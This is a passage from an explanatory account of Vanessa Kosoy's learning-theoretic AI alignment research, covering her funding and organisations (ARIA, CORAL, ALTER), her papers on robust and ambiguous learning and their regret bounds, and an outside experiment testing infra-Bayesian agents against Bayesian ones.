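The theorists in the programme were to design mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe the world, define what counts as safe and write proofs that a computer can check quickly. ARIA wanted the languages to represent several kinds of uncertainty. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page lists imprecise probability, the field that credal sets belong to, among the group's areas of expertise. Kosoy probably contributed in that area, but the page gives no separate aim for her project and names no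 one else on the project's team.

ARIA does not list how much each project received. Innovate UK KTN's notice of the competition, *Safeguarded AI*, advertised up to £3.5 million in total for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected. An equal split would have given each project about £220,000 to £350,000, but ARIA went on to list 22 projects. By November 2025 ARIA had labelled Kosoy's project "Closed", as it now labels six others. ARIA gives no reason or end date, and Kosoy still credited it with support in October 2026.

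### CORAL and the two ALTERs

In May 2024 Kosoy's online profile described her as an alignment researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. By June 2025 she was listing her affiliation on papers as CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Neither the profile nor CORAL's later fundraising appeal explains how the laboratory began or why she wanted one separate from ALTER.

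CORAL and ALTER remain closely linked. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, and she writes that her research for both is "one and the same" as her doctoral research. She also kept her ALTER e-mail address on a paper that listed CORAL as an affiliation. However, ALTER is an Israeli charity that also works on several other causes, and CORAL works only on the learning-theoretic agenda and gives its location as Delaware.

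An American project has the same initials as ALTER. Its donation page, *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, describes it as supporting researchers in learning-theoretic alignment. The project is fiscally sponsored, which means an existing nonprofit holds its money and takes legal responsibility for it. Another version of the page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, drops "Affiliate" and places the project in San Francisco. This is probably the American project that hired Gergely Szűcs.

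CORAL may have grown out of it. Both are American and support people working on the agenda. A donor lottery helped pay for CORAL, much as a lottery winner had earlier promised to pay for a researcher. But neither donation page mentions CORAL, and two organisations with the same purpose could easily share a donor.

### The search for a third researcher

Kosoy posted *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. She asked for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, which then consisted of her and Alex Appel. The appeal is undated, but Manifund already showed it as unfunded in March 2026, so she probably wrote it in 2025 or early 2026.

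Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, eight times the value of ALTER's prize. The money came from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. The last two paid Kosoy directly rather than through CORAL. MIRI was therefore still supporting her after it turned towards policy.

The new researcher could have worked on how a learner might exploit the fact that the world is built from simpler parts. Doing so could greatly reduce the data and computation the learner needs, and Kosoy thought this might also explain why deep learning works so well. CORAL was also studying agents that reason about their own reasoning, and ways around the grain-of-truth problem.

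The money would have covered a salary, overheads and conference travel for about a year. Kosoy warned that she might find nobody suitable or hire someone without enough skill. Unlike in 2022, she planned to train the new person.

The appeal raised nothing, but by October 2026 CORAL had another researcher, Vinayak Pathak, who wrote a paper with Kosoy that month. The paper's acknowledgements include ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder that was not among the five in the appeal. This new money may have helped Pathak fill the vacant place, but the paper does not include the date or terms on which Pathak joined.

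### Writing for learning theorists

Kosoy had published much of her earlier work on LessWrong, but from 2024 she also did research at universities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studies the repeated-choice problems now known as robust bandits. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a specialist in learning theory, supervised her. She then became a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, so her papers list its Faculty of Mathematics as her affiliation.

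The thesis deals with problems that may have infinitely many options. Its algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of what each option guarantees and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Either the estimate is right and the learner has found the best option, or it is wrong and the learner gains information that narrows its beliefs, which can happen only a limited number of times. Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2025.

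She announced the thesis on LessWrong as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits", but its title uses "imprecise", an established term among people who study sets of probabilities. Appel and Kosoy's next paper was called "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" on LessWrong and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) at the Conference on Learning Theory. Specialists could tell from the academic titles what kind of problem to expect without knowing infra-Bayesianism.

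Appel and Kosoy extended the regret bounds to some problems in which actions change the state of the world. In one type of problem, each hypothesis recommends an action in every state and guarantees that this action will do well enough on a combination of immediate reward and a score for the next state. It makes no predictions about the other actions. The list of unfinished work in 2021 had included regret bounds beyond toy settings.

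Kosoy (2025) applied partial hypotheses to prediction in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. In her first example, a moving car, physics limits where the car can be a moment from now, but the learner cannot predict whether the driver will brake, so a sensible prediction is a set of possible positions. The set must include what actually happens and exclude everything the true hypothesis rules out. Without the second requirement, a learner could always succeed by predicting that anything might happen.

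The second condition makes learning harder, because a learner may never get evidence that its prediction was too broad. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 hypotheses, and the answer is always 0 or 1. Each hypothesis requires the answer 1 in a different situation and allows either answer everywhere else. In ordinary prediction with 1,000 hypotheses, a learner that follows the majority makes at most about ten mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Here, a learner that predicts "only 1" and sees a 0 eliminates just one hypothesis. If it allows both answers and sees a 1, it may have made a mistake that the 1 doesn't reveal, so even the best learner can make 999 mistakes.

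Kosoy proved that, depending on the hypothesis class, the worst-case number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows as √*N* up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to *N*. The √*N* case does not occur in ordinary prediction. The theorem still requires the truth to be among the hypotheses, and it leaves out probabilities. The paper's introduction uses examples such as suggesting emojis and compressing files, and does not mention AI safety. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026.

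### A learner that can run in practice

The earlier theorems on robust bandits bounded how much reward a learner would lose, but not how long it would take to choose an option. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) looked for cases in which a learner can lose little reward and also choose quickly.

They describe the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from a known class. In each round, the learner chooses an option, and the adversary chooses any probability distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that option. The learner then sees an outcome drawn at random from that distribution and receives the corresponding reward. The benchmark is again the best guaranteed average reward.

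In the case Kosoy and Pathak solve, the options form a ball, as do the outcomes, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, the option might be a number *x* between −1 and 1, the outcome a pair of numbers in a disc of radius 1, and the reward the sum of the pair. The true hypothesis might fix the average of the first number at half of *x* and put no constraint on the second. If the learner chooses *x* = 1, the first number averages 0.5. Since the average outcome must also lie in the disc, the adversary can't push the second number's average below about −0.87, so the average reward is at least −0.37. If the learner chooses *x* = 0, the average reward could be as low as −1. The learner should therefore settle on *x* = 1, but it has to discover this from noisy outcomes.

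Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple method that divides the *T* rounds into blocks of *n* rounds. The learner sticks to one option for a whole block, so that averaging the outcomes removes most of the noise. It also keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) representing the combinations of option and average outcome that it treats as possible. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome for some option, the learner tries that option. Otherwise it picks the option with the best worst case. The ellipsoid starts small, and whenever a block's average falls outside it, the learner enlarges it to include that average.

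A block that leads to an enlargement can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to *n*. Every enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of such blocks grows only as the logarithm of *n*. Each of the other blocks reduces the reward by about √*n*. Longer blocks lose more reward when they lead to an enlargement, but shorter ones leave more noise in the averages. The best compromise is a block length of about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, which gives a total regret of the same order. For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret of the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

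Their better method recalculates the average after every outcome and ends the block once the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. It penalises outcomes outside the ellipsoid more the further they are from its centre, instead of treating them as impossible. Regret falls to the order of √*T*, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. No method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which theorists had already proved the same limit.

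Both methods run in polynomial time. The difficult step is finding the option with the best worst case, which is a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximisation that a known algorithm can solve accurately enough.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the set of all ways to divide probability among a finite list of events. It also happens if the options form a general solid with flat faces, or if the equations may multiply the option by the outcome. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The simplex result is a particular problem because many ordinary decisions have a finite list of possible outcomes. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a method might still work well on most of the problems an agent meets.

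Kosoy and Pathak call their work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may require. Choices in their game have no lasting effect on later rounds, so the learner cannot fall into a trap. They leave open whether their techniques would work in the broader settings that Appel and Kosoy studied.

Kosoy had once said that the field simply needed more theorists, and AI models did some of a theorist's work on this paper. Kosoy and Pathak spent a few months discussing the problem with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and then GPT 6. They proved most of the hardness results and the *T*<sup>2/3</sup> bound themselves. GPT 6 Astra, working from their notes, then improved the bound to √*T*, which became the main theorem. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the researchers' notes and instructions, over several rounds of revision.

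### An experiment by outsiders

Few people outside Kosoy's group had tried to turn infra-Bayesianism into working software. In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presented a first proof of concept. Its fourteen lead authors worked under Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. SPAR and an organisation called Kairos funded the work. None of the authors lists an affiliation with CORAL or ALTER, but the paper cites Kosoy and Appel's original posts and Brittany Gelb's newer introductions to the theory. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper.

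The team first checked that their agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it had no infra-Bayesian uncertainty. They then gave it two options, one giving a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other giving the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change unpredictably within those ranges. The agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4, and its worst possible regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents.

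This was a weak test because the team had made each Bayesian agent certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent would also have chosen the second option if it had considered every permitted combination equally likely.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box held $10 or nothing and the other held $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was below. The team had told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

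The most informative experiment involved traps. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent was not told which was which. In risky worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward also had some chance of causing a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior for how common risky worlds were did equally well. A Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, and its median regret was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the other two.

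When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its caution raised its median regret to 39.6. A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs had a median regret of 0.4 and suffered a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs. Regret here meant the loss compared with the best policy for the actual world, whereas Kosoy's theorems use the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. The infra-Bayesian agent was therefore a useful alternative to a Bayesian agent that badly underestimated the danger, but it gave up reward when the world was mostly safe. It could handle only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions that did not change the state of the world. The team was still working on multi-step decisions.
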